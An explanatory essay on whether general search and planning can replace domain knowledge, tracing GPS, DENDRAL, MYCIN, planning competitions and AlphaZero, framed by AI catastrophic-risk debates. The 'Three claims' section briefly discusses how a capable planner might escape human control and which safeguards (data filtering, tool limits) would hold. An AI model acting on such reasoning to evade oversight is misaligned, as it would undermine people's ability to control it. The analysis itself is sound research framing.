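# Can general search and planning make an AI system dangerous without domain knowledge?

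## What is the difference between general problem-solving and domain knowledge?

In artificial intelligence (AI), general problem-solving means finding solutions by methods that work in many fields. Domain knowledge consists of the facts, rules and skills that help in one field and not in most others, such as how to win a chess endgame, which software a bank runs, or how to keep a cell culture alive. Researchers have argued over how far general methods can make up for missing knowledge since the 1950s, when an early program was named General Problem Solver. The argument now also matters for safety because, in some accounts of catastrophic risk, a system good enough at search and planning would become dangerous in fields that nobody taught it.

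An AI system might plan well enough to schedule a shipping fleet, prove hard theorems and play any board game from the rulebook, even though its developers never taught it computer security or biology. If someone asked it to break into a power company's network or help make a biological weapon, people who worry about general planning ability would expect it to treat its ignorance as another obstacle and start by finding out how such networks work. Sceptics answer that a plan is only as good as the planner's predictions about each step, and that those predictions depend on facts that reasoning alone does not supply. For example, the system would not know which server an administrator forgot to update, or why a procedure that looks right on paper fails in the laboratory.

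Both requests concern a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause or substantially help large-scale harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under that framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, although Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company has begun to rewrite it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers radiological and nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. OpenAI has already placed its model Astra at its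 highest level of cybersecurity risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

### What a planner needs

Search means generating and comparing possible solutions until one meets a test. Someone who has forgotten the code of a four-digit lock can search by trying all 10,000 codes in order. This takes patience but no understanding of locks, provided the person can enter a code and see whether the lock opens.

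Planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. It requires a world model, which is a representation that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The map in a car's navigation system is a simple world model. If the map still shows a bridge that a flood destroyed, a better route-finding method will only produce the same wrong route faster.

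A search also needs a way to recognise success, such as a verifier, which is a check that reliably shows whether a proposed solution works. In the lock example, the verifier is whether the lock opens. Chess has a perfect verifier in the rule for checkmate. Hacking often has a good one, since the intruder either gains access or does not. Biology has fewer verifiers, and many take days or weeks of laboratory work. Most sizeable searches also depend on a heuristic, a rule or score for deciding which options to try first.

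Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, defined knowledge in a way that ties it closely to problem-solving. In *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), an agent has goals, a body that can act and a stock of knowledge, and one law governs its behaviour: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever makes this selection possible. Anyone who knows the agent's goals, knowledge and means of acting can predict what it will do without knowing how it works inside.

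Newell acknowledged that his agent is an idealisation. Real systems run out of time long before they have used everything they know. Better search brings a real system closer to the ideal by getting more out of the same knowledge, and in some fields this helps a great deal. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine, in principle, the value of every possible position, so a player who knows them needs only time to work out what follows. The password on a particular server cannot be worked out from general rules, so someone has to find it by guessing, looking or asking. Much of the dispute is about how much of the knowledge in a dangerous field can be worked out, like the value of a chess position, and how much has to be discovered, like a password.

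### What knowledge saves

Chess also shows what working everything out would cost. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. A program that looks ten moves ahead, counting the moves of both players, and considers every possibility must therefore examine 35 × 35 × 35 and so on, ten times over:

35^10 ≈ 2.8 × 10^15 lines of play.

At a billion lines per second, this takes about a month for a single decision. Looking one move further multiplies the work by 35 and takes about three years. Even a computer a thousand times as fast would get not quite two moves further in the same month.

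Now suppose that the program has enough knowledge of chess to pick out three candidate moves in each position and ignore the other 32. The count falls to

3^10 = 59,049 lines,

which the same computer finishes in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Given the full month, it could look 32 moves ahead instead of ten. The saving also grows with depth. Each extra move multiplies the advantage of the knowledgeable program by almost twelve, so knowledge is worth most in long plans, and the plans in arguments about catastrophic risk tend to be long.

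A heuristic that narrows the search to three candidate moves at each step saves computation, but it can make a program miss the best plan, a problem exhaustive search never has. If the right move is among the three candidates 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the search keeps the whole correct line over ten moves only about 60 percent of the time.

The figure of 2.8 × 10^15 somewhat overstates the work a general method must do. Chess programs have long used alpha-beta pruning, a technique that contains no knowledge of chess and skips any branch that cannot affect the result, given the lines already examined. At its best, it reduces the work in this example to about 105 million lines, which take a tenth of a second to search. But it does this well only when the program tries the strongest moves first. Ordering moves this way is the job of a heuristic, so the general method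 still does far better with some knowledge to guide it.

This arithmetic is the same whether a grandmaster wrote the knowledge down or the program discovered it alone, but the difference matters a great deal when judging whether a system could be dangerous.

### Four ways for knowledge to get in

A supposedly general system can get domain knowledge from the problem statement, the heuristic, the training data, and what it learns while it works. The phrase "without domain knowledge" means something different in each case.

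The statement of the problem is the easiest to overlook. Newell's example was a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corner squares cut off. A program that represents the task as laying dominoes in every possible arrangement faces an enormous search, but one that represents it as counting black and white squares solves it at once. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Whoever chose to count colours solved most of the problem, and Newell remarked that nobody had yet found a reasonable way to turn choosing a good representation into a problem that an AI system could tackle.

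The rules of a game are a form of domain knowledge. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) wrote that their program AlphaZero had "no domain knowledge except the game rules". That is a large exception, because the rules of a board game provide an exact model of what each move does and an exact test of the result. Someone trying to break into a computer network starts without a complete list of possible moves and can't be certain what each one will do.

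Whether a heuristic counts as domain knowledge usually depends on whether people wrote it. Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time, scored positions using features that experts had crafted over many years, including piece values, pawn structure and king safety. A system is free of domain knowledge in this sense if nobody gave it such a scoring method. It may well have learned its own, in which case it has plenty of domain knowledge by the time anyone tests it.

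General-purpose models, the systems that people actually worry about, can have domain knowledge that their developers never set out to teach. Developers train these models on broad data for many kinds of task; large language models are the main example. The training data usually includes security manuals, software documentation and microbiology textbooks. Developers can truthfully say they never trained a model to hack, even though it may hold more written knowledge of hacking than most professionals. To build the planner in the opening example, which knows nothing about security, developers would have to use data filtering, removing security material from the training data so thoroughly that the model could not reconstruct the subject from what was left.

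A system can also gain domain knowledge while it works. A model that can open web pages, run commands and read error messages may start a task knowing nothing about the field and be well informed an hour later. How much it can learn this way depends partly on its harness, the software around the model that handles its memory, its tools and its contact with the task, and even more on the field. A mistaken command on a computer returns an error message within a second, and the system can try again thousands of times a day, whereas a mistake in a biological experiment may not show for a week and may leave no sign of which step was at fault. "Without domain knowledge" therefore describes only the system's starting point, unless the testers also cut off every means of learning.

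Two systems can both be called untaught and still have very little in common. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it was given the exact rules of the games it played. A language model with no special training in security has no such rules to work from, though it has learned from a large record of human experience. The success of either system is weak evidence about the other, and even weaker evidence about a planner that has neither exact rules nor human experience to draw on.

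### Three claims

Arguments about dangerous AI often run together three separate claims:

1. Search can replace knowledge. With enough computation, a system can work out what it needs to know from the problem itself.
2. General ability can acquire the missing knowledge quickly. The system does need to know the field, but it can read, experiment and ask its way there in little time.
3. Knowledge is the bottleneck, and general ability does little to remove it. What the system lacks is scarce, unwritten or slow to collect, and better reasoning hardly speeds up the collecting.

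The boldest claim is that search can replace knowledge. The branching calculation counts against this as a general rule, but it remains plausible where the rules are exact and solutions are easy to check. A system that performed well with no relevant training data and no chance to learn from outside would be evidence for the claim.

People who claim that a general problem-solver could acquire domain knowledge quickly accept that such knowledge is necessary, so the inefficiency of blind search is not an objection to their claim. They can point out that humans reached the Moon even though evolution gave them no instinct for rocketry. This is good evidence that one kind of mind can master fields that evolution did not prepare it for, but poor evidence about speed, since the journey took centuries of recorded observation and many failed experiments. For safety, the dispute is about speed, because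 overseers would have time to notice a system that needed ten years of laboratory work to become dangerous, but not one that needed only a weekend with the public literature.

Those who see knowledge as the bottleneck tend to stress tacit knowledge, the practical skills people learn by doing and seldom write down. One of Anthropic's thresholds seems to rest on a similar view. It applies to systems that could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to new chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic compares to recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The wording supports the idea that expertise is the obstacle today but leaves open how long it will remain one, and a company would be unlikely to set such a threshold if it thought no model could reach it. Google sorts misuse risks by field but expects any assessment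 of them to involve abilities that apply across fields, such as reasoning, agency and tool use.

The choice of safeguards depends on which claim is right. If knowledge is the bottleneck, then keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a strong safeguard, and progress in mathematics or programming should cause little alarm about biology. If capable systems acquire knowledge quickly, filtering only delays the danger, and the controls that matter are limits on what a system can read, run and order from a supplier. If search could replace knowledge, neither kind of control would hold for long against a system with enough computing power. The argument that a capable planner would escape human control also assumes that search can replace knowledge or that the planner can acquire it quickly, because the planner would have to overcome people, institutions and security systems that it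 may never have studied.

Different claims may be right in different fields. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the performance of general-purpose systems as "jagged", because they succeed at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. A result in one field is therefore an unreliable guide to another. Search might be nearly sufficient in a board game, while fast learning might matter most in software, where feedback is easy to get. In biology, slow experiments might hold back even an excellent reasoner.

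## Why did early AI turn from general methods to expert knowledge?

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, hoping that one program could handle a wide range of tasks. By the late 1970s, many of the best-known AI programs each worked in a single narrow field, such as blood infections or the chemistry of amines, and relied on hundreds of rules taken from specialists. Researchers changed course partly because they had to give GPS so much help before it could start on a problem, and partly because those who tried specialised rules found that the rules could cut the computing by a factor of thousands.

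### Means-ends analysis on a small puzzle

GPS used a method called means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, looked up an operator (an allowed action) that reduces differences of that kind, and tried to apply it. If the operator did not fit the present state, GPS set a subgoal of changing the state so that the operator would fit.

Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, follows the program through a puzzle in symbolic logic. The task is to turn

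R and (if not P, then Q)

into

(Q or P) and R

using only approved rewriting rules. One rule swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Another replaces "if A, then B" with "not A, or B". Leaving out false starts, means-ends analysis solves it like this:

1. Compare the two expressions. Both join two parts with "and", but R comes first in one and last in the other. This is a difference of position, and the swap rule changes position. Applying it gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
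2. Compare again. The right-hand parts now match, but the left-hand part has an "if-then" where the goal has an "or". This is a difference of connective, so GPS looks up the rule that replaces "if-then". The result is "not not P, or Q", the two negations cancel, and the whole expression becomes "(P or Q) and R".
3. Compare again. P and Q are in the wrong order, so the swap rule applies to the left-hand part and gives "(Q or P) and R".
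4. Compare once more, find no difference, and stop.

Blind search would try every rule in every place where it fits, then do the same to each result. GPS finishes in three rewritings because each difference leads to a useful rule, but people had set up that connection in advance. They supplied the notation for states, the operators and the conditions for using them, the kinds of difference and the tests that detect them, a ranking of differences by importance, and a table that connected each difference to the operators that might remove it. Even the cancelling of double negatives in step 2 came from the material on logic.

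Newell kept this material apart from the general core, which dealt only with abstract objects, operators and differences. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, and the material on logic took up another 2,100. A second subject, the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, needed 900 words. These included a special routine for moving people across a river, because the puzzle's moves did not fit the format used for logic. Anyone adding a third subject had to go through about twenty headings.

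### What GPS could solve

Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, examined how to describe more kinds of problem to the program. Their book *GPS* (1969) covered eleven tasks, including simple integrals, parsing a sentence, continuing a series of letters, measuring out water with two jugs and the Tower of Hanoi. This was a broad range for a single program at the time, but the problems were small, and most were puzzles that a patient person could finish without special training.

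The Tower of Hanoi shows how much could depend on the table. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. If whoever prepares the task ranks the position of the largest disc as the most important difference, means-ends analysis goes straight to the solution. To move the largest disc, the program first clears the next largest out of the way, and so on down the stack. If the ranking starts with the smallest disc, the same method puts small discs in place and then has to move them again. Most of the insight needed to solve the puzzle is therefore in the ranking.

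Means-ends analysis also has trouble when reaching the goal requires temporarily moving away from it. In the river puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In every solution, two people must at some point row back from the far side. If the only difference in the table is the number of people still to cross, the method has no basis for choosing that trip.

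Memory also limited the size of the problems that could be solved. In the 1963 version, each goal took 100 to 150 words of memory. About 16,000 words were available, enough for between 107 and 160 goals if nothing else was stored there. If the number of goals grew as in the chess calculation, a poorly guided search would fill that space within a few steps. Sacerdoti, a researcher on automatic planning, later judged such general strategies "insufficient in practice for solving problems of any significant complexity".

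### Generality against power

Newell's explanation, in a 1969 paper on ill-structured problems, was that the generality of a method and its power are inversely related. He used the term "weak methods" for methods like those in GPS, which apply widely because they need little information about the problem. The weakest is generate-and-test, which needs only a way to produce candidates and a way to recognise a solution. Hill climbing also needs a way to tell which of two candidates is better. Means-ends analysis needs operators, differences and a table connecting them. Each added requirement rules out some problems but gives the method more information to use on the rest.

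In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Bennett and Dietterich tried to turn this into a theory of how general methods become specialised ones. They started from generate-and-test and moved knowledge from the test into the generator. For example, a naive program could solve x + 3 = 10 by generating whole numbers and testing each in the equation. Someone who knows algebra could rearrange the equation and write a program that generates only 7 and needs no test. The second program is far faster but solves only that equation, while the first could also solve x² + 2x = 35 with only a new test.

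Bennett and Dietterich hoped to derive all the weak methods this way but couldn't. Some derivations also required someone to reformulate the problem before the knowledge would fit into the generator. Newell had noticed the same gap in the domino puzzle, where finding the solution depends mostly on choosing the right representation.

The trade-off between breadth and power applies to single methods. A system could still have both if it had many specialised methods and could choose among them, or if it could make new ones as needed.

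### DENDRAL

The most influential evidence for the value of specialised knowledge came from chemistry. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, was looking for a scientific task he could use to study reasoning from data to hypotheses. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested one from his work for NASA, which planned to look for signs of life on Mars with a mass spectrometer. This instrument breaks molecules apart with a beam of electrons and records how many fragments of each mass result. A chemist then works out which arrangement of atoms would break up that way.

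The number of possible arrangements grows quickly. A ring-free molecule with eight carbon atoms and the maximum number of hydrogen atoms can take 18 forms. Adding one nitrogen atom and one oxygen atom raises the number to 2,727. Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan developed Heuristic DENDRAL for this task. It was essentially a generate-and-test system. A generator listed structures, and a predictor worked out the spectrum each would produce and compared it with the real one.

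Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), reported how far chemical knowledge cut down the list for five amino acids:

| Amino acid | Possible structures | Left after rules on chemical stability | Left after rules on the spectrum | Final rank of the true structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycine | 38 | 12 | 8 | 1st |
| Alanine | 216 | 50 | 3 | 1st |
| Serine | 324 | 40 | 10 | 1st |
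| Threonine | 1,758 | 238 | 2 | 1st |
| Leucine | about 10,000 | 3,275 | 288 | tied for 2nd |

The stability rules remove structures that would fall apart, regardless of the spectrum. The second set of rules uses the spectrum while the generator is still building a molecule. For example, a cluster of two carbon, three hydrogen and two oxygen atoms has a mass of 59. If the spectrum has no peak at 59, the generator drops every structure that would contain this cluster. The group jokingly called this "the zero-order theory of mass spectrometry" because it was so crude. Yet for threonine, the two sets of rules together cut the list of structures from 1,758 to two.

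The crude theory failed on more complicated molecules, so the group tried consulting the predictor's full theory at every step. This failed too, partly because the full theory was too slow to run that often. It was also most informative about the ends of a molecule, but the generator built from the centre outwards, so the useful information came too late to save much work. More knowledge did not help the program until it was in a form that the search could use with little computation.

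Specialised rules solved that problem. Before the search began, the program used them to infer pieces of the molecule from features of the spectrum, and the generator then treated those pieces as fixed units. For amines, Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialised methods could be as much as 30,000 times faster than the most general ones in the same program. The comparison is unusually direct because the two kinds of method shared a task, a machine and a programming team, but the figure is the developers' own upper estimate.

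The rules came from people. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe in *DENDRAL* how Lederberg first got the program running on his own knowledge, then showed it to Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry at Stanford. Djerassi saw at once how little it could do. The group asked what he knew that the program didn't, and Alan Duffield, a chemist from his laboratory, then worked with Buchanan almost daily to write that knowledge down. In *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969) credited the program's power "in large measure" to this chemical knowledge.

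Even so, DENDRAL's expertise in one family of molecules did not carry over to the next. By 1971 it matched the best human performance on some families, but its developers called it "a novice, or worse" for most of chemistry.

They favoured a variant of the "big switch" theory, in which a general problem-solver is a collection of specialised methods together with a way of choosing the right one. They also suspected that the important problem was how to acquire the specialised rules, rather than how to tune a specialist by adding more.

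### The knowledge principle

Feigenbaum and colleagues presented their now-famous generalisation, "knowledge is power", in a 1968 talk and first published it in the 1971 paper. Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum expanded it into the knowledge principle in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They argued that a system performs well mainly because of what it knows about its field, including concepts, facts, methods, models and heuristics. Lindsay and colleagues add that, on this view, even a simple method of inference is enough if the system has the necessary knowledge.

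Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed the breadth hypothesis, which says that a system can cope with situations its builders did not foresee only if it can fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with facts from distant fields. A medical program given a case outside its rules, for example, would need basic facts about what a patient is, what people eat and what happens when someone stops drinking. They therefore saw knowledge as the source of flexibility as well as skill, and thought the way to build a general system was to give it an enormous amount of knowledge about everything.

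The knowledge principle is hard to refute as stated because it counts "methods" and "heuristics" as knowledge, so every improvement supports it, even a better search technique. The useful version is the narrower claim that, on a given task, adding knowledge of the field helps more than adding general reasoning ability. Two kinds of test are relevant to this claim.

### Doctors and planners

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It combined several hundred if-then rules from specialists with a short general procedure that worked backwards from a question to the rules that might answer it.

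In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten cases of meningitis to MYCIN and to five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. They also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside experts judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one set came from a computer. MYCIN received 52 of a possible 80 favourable ratings, or 65 percent. The five faculty members received between 34 and 50, and the student received 24.

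MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, too few to show that it was better. But the study does show that a program with almost no general intelligence could match specialists on a narrow task, as the knowledge principle predicts. The researchers found further support when they removed MYCIN's medical rules and kept its reasoning procedure, calling the result EMYCIN. EMYCIN couldn't diagnose anything without rules, but it could interpret breathing tests once they gave it a new set about the lungs.

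A fairer test compares hand-written knowledge with strong general methods, and the 2002 International Planning Competition included several. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2003) describes eleven fully automatic planners and three that also used hand-written advice. All fourteen received formal descriptions of the available actions in fields such as satellite observation and parcel delivery. For the three advised planners, people also wrote rules for each field, such as never to unload a parcel before it reaches its destination, or recipes for breaking a large task into smaller ones.

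The three planners with advice solved nearly everything they attempted:

- TLPlan solved all 894 of its problems.
- TALplanner solved all 610.
- SHOP2 solved 899 of 904.

Among the automatic planners, LPG solved 372 of 428 problems and FF solved 237 of 284, while several others solved fewer than one in five. The planners did not all attempt the same problems, so their success rates are not a strict ranking. But the organisers had added larger problems for the planners with advice, which makes those planners' near-perfect scores more impressive. Those scores don't include the hours people spent writing and correcting the rules.

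FF worked without a table like the one GPS needed. It estimated its distance from the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, in which no action undoes what another has achieved, and it derived that version from the action descriptions alone. So by 2002 a general method could compute some of its own guidance and solve 83 percent of the problems it tried. Human knowledge still gave a clear advantage, but the general method it was compared with was much stronger than GPS.

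### Brittle experts

Expert systems spread through industry in the 1980s, and their users found that the systems failed abruptly on problems their rules didn't cover. John McCarthy gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the disease long before the course ended. MYCIN had no rule about replacing lost fluid and no broader knowledge of illness from which to derive one. Lenat and Feigenbaum made the same complaint in their paper, remarking that a medical program asked about a rusty old car might diagnose measles.

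Expert systems also took a lot of work to maintain. XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, was among the great commercial successes of the period. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year.

Some expertise was also hard to get out of the experts. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a record of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, participant Denny Brown tells a story about people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. The experts cannot explain what they look for, so they teach beginners by having them guess and telling them whether each guess is right. An engineer who asks an expert for rules will miss this kind of tacit knowledge.

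Lenat tried to overcome brittleness by writing down common sense as well. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to encode in formal logic the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as that someone who has died stays dead. His 1987 paper with Feigenbaum set out three stages. People would first enter a broad base of knowledge by hand. The system would then know enough to learn mostly by reading, a stage Lenat hoped it would reach in the mid-1990s. Eventually it would make discoveries of its own.

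Cyc found some commercial uses, but the second stage never took over from the first. Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a history of the project, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. After four decades the system had not shown general competence, which is strong evidence against the expectation that enough hand-written facts would produce flexible intelligence. It is weaker evidence against the knowledge principle itself, because the problem could be the logical format, or the speed at which people can type in facts, rather than the amount of knowledge that intelligence requires. Large language models give some support to the explanation about speed, since they have far wider knowledge than Cyc and acquired it from text that people had written for other purposes.

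### Who has to write the knowledge down?

By 1977 some researchers were calling the move from search to knowledge a paradigm change. Newell (1983) doubted this in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that heuristic search kept appearing in knowledge-based programs, and that where it did not, the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge people had put in. Chess programs that examined a million positions per move were also doing well with comparatively little expertise. DENDRAL combined an exhaustive generator with rules that limited what it generated, and neither would have identified threonine without the other.

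Lindsay and colleagues, who worked on DENDRAL, concede that its success did not settle whether general methods or expert knowledge was the better approach, even though attempts at general systems were failing at the time. GPS ran on a machine with about 32,000 words of memory, so its failures reflect the limits of the hardware as well as the method. They are therefore weak evidence about what search can do with billions of times as much computation. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues for general methods by drawing on the history of AI as computation grew.

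Hand-written rules required far fewer examples than machine learning, which mattered more when labelled data was scarce. At the 2018 meeting, Feigenbaum said that his generation had wanted a "gold bar" from each expert, with all the rules of good judgment packed together, whereas machine learning collects "gold dust". He said the program on lung function used roughly 400 rules and 215 cases. Peter Friedland, another participant, pointed out that so few cases were enough only because the doctors had given explanations as well as diagnoses. A system that learns to recognise skin diseases from labelled photographs needs no explanations, but by Feigenbaum's estimate it needs something like 100,000 examples. Reid Smith, who had built expert systems for the oil industry, could not recall ever seeing that many labelled examples in those years. Without that much data, asking an expert was often the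 only practical way to get the knowledge.

The DENDRAL group had already started on an alternative. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) described Meta-DENDRAL, a program that inferred plausible general rules from data and then tried to organise them into a theory. By 1976 it had produced rules for how certain steroids break up in a mass spectrometer, and the group published them in a chemistry journal. Chemists still supplied the data and the vocabulary for describing molecules, but the program found the new rules itself.

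Of the three claims about dangerous AI, this history most weakens the claim that search can replace knowledge. Where researchers could compare the two directly, as with the amines and the planning competition, specialised knowledge gave a large advantage. The history is much weaker evidence against the danger of a system that acquires knowledge quickly, because GPS, MYCIN and the planners depended on human experts and could not read a textbook or run an experiment themselves.

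## How far does search go when the rules are given?

Board games are the clearest example of how a program can acquire the knowledge to master a field without human experts. The rules are short and exact, the result is indisputable, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. In the two decades after 1997, the strongest programs went from relying on grandmasters' advice to learning everything except the rules by playing against themselves.

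### From grandmasters' advice to self-play

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It combined a very fast alpha-beta search with a formula that grandmasters helped design for scoring the positions where the search stopped. Silver and colleagues explain in their AlphaZero paper that the leading chess programs kept this basic design for the next twenty years. None of them could play another game without a great deal of human work.

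The approach failed in Go, where players place stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround territory and a stone's value can depend on a fight a hundred moves later. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist managed to find good heuristics for Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which a program becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward. AlphaGo first imitated the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against copies of itself (self-play).

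The next version, AlphaGo Zero, did not learn from human experts. It began with the rules of Go and a neural network set to random values. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced it in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Two months later DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used almost the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

### How the search trains the network

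AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions quickly with a slower tree search. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move, higher for moves that look more promising, and a value between −1 and +1 that predicts the result of the game. The search runs hundreds of simulations before each move (800 in AlphaZero's training, 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's). Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average score of every move along the line.

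At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where:

- s is the position and a is a legal move.
- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through a.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave to a before any search.
- N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that chose a, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s.
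- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Q favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula favours moves that the network likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. Suppose that c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three legal moves:

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 + 0.60 × 10/81 = 0.17 |
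| B | 0.00 | 0.35 | 16 | 0.00 + 0.35 × 10/17 = 0.21 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.02 + 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.12 |

The next simulation tries B, even though A has the better average. If B then turns out well, the search visits it more and more often. If B ends with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, the search recommends it with a probability of 0.75, up from the network's first guess of 0.35.

The program picks its move from these improved probabilities, plays the game to the end and records who won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

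(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small term that discourages extreme settings. Here z is the actual result and v the network's prediction of it, so the squared term is large when the network misjudged the game. The sum is taken over all moves and compares the search's probabilities π with the network's own probabilities p. In the example, training pushes the network's probability for B from 0.35 towards 0.75. The next search starts from the better guess and can improve on it again.

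This loop could have trained the network on its own mistakes, since the search relies on the network's values. The result z prevents this because the rules determine it. Even when the network confidently misjudges a type of position, finished games keep providing evidence against that judgment.

### What self-play achieved

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method and type of network but also relied on human games and handcrafted features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

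To see what human data contributed, the researchers also trained an identical network to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one and played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day and reached a higher level of play.

AlphaZero repeated the result in three games, each time playing a 100-game match against a leading program:

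| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions across 64 processor threads, which probably weakened it somewhat, so the exact margin in chess is not very informative. The difference in method is more informative. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, almost 900 times as many, so AlphaZero must have been choosing far better positions to examine, as in the earlier calculation with three candidate moves.

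AlphaZero trained on chess for only nine hours, but it needed a huge number of games to learn. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate them, so the training took about 45,000 chip-hours, or five years on a single chip. A person playing one-hour games day and night would need about 5,000 years to play the same 44 million games. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson drew opposite conclusions from this kind of progress. Which measure of speed matters, elapsed time or number of games, depends on whether a field allows so much practice.

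### Where the knowledge went

In a tournament at five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. With search switched off, so that the program simply played the move its network rated highest, the rating fell to 3,055. A gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although this is an extrapolation.

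Yet 3,055 is a high rating for a player that never looks ahead. The AlphaGo version that defeated the European champion in 2015 was rated only slightly higher, at 3,144, and it used a full search running on 176 graphics processors. The network had stored much of what a search would otherwise have to work out at every move, and could use it immediately.

AlphaGo Zero learned some of the same things that human Go players learn. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer some that professionals had not known. It was surprisingly late to understand "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons. In chess, AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human openings for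 itself.

These results therefore give limited support to the claim that search can replace knowledge. No person had to supply any skill at Go, which is a striking success for general methods, since expert systems had relied on knowledge supplied by people. But search played terribly at the start of training, when the network was random and held no knowledge of the game. Search became powerful by producing domain knowledge that the network retained and later searches could use.

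AlphaZero's knowledge was also confined to one game. DeepMind trained a separate player for each game, and nothing the chess player learned could help the shogi player. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. That is true of the training algorithm, but each trained player, like Deep Blue, could play only one game.

People supplied a little more than the rules. They matched the network's structure to a grid, and in AlphaGo Zero they also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the position's value. AlphaZero still did well without using these symmetries. Describing chess moves to the network as a plain list, instead of by their geometry, slowed training slightly and hardly changed the final result. Solving Newell's domino puzzle had mostly been a matter of choosing the right representation,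 but this method worked with several.

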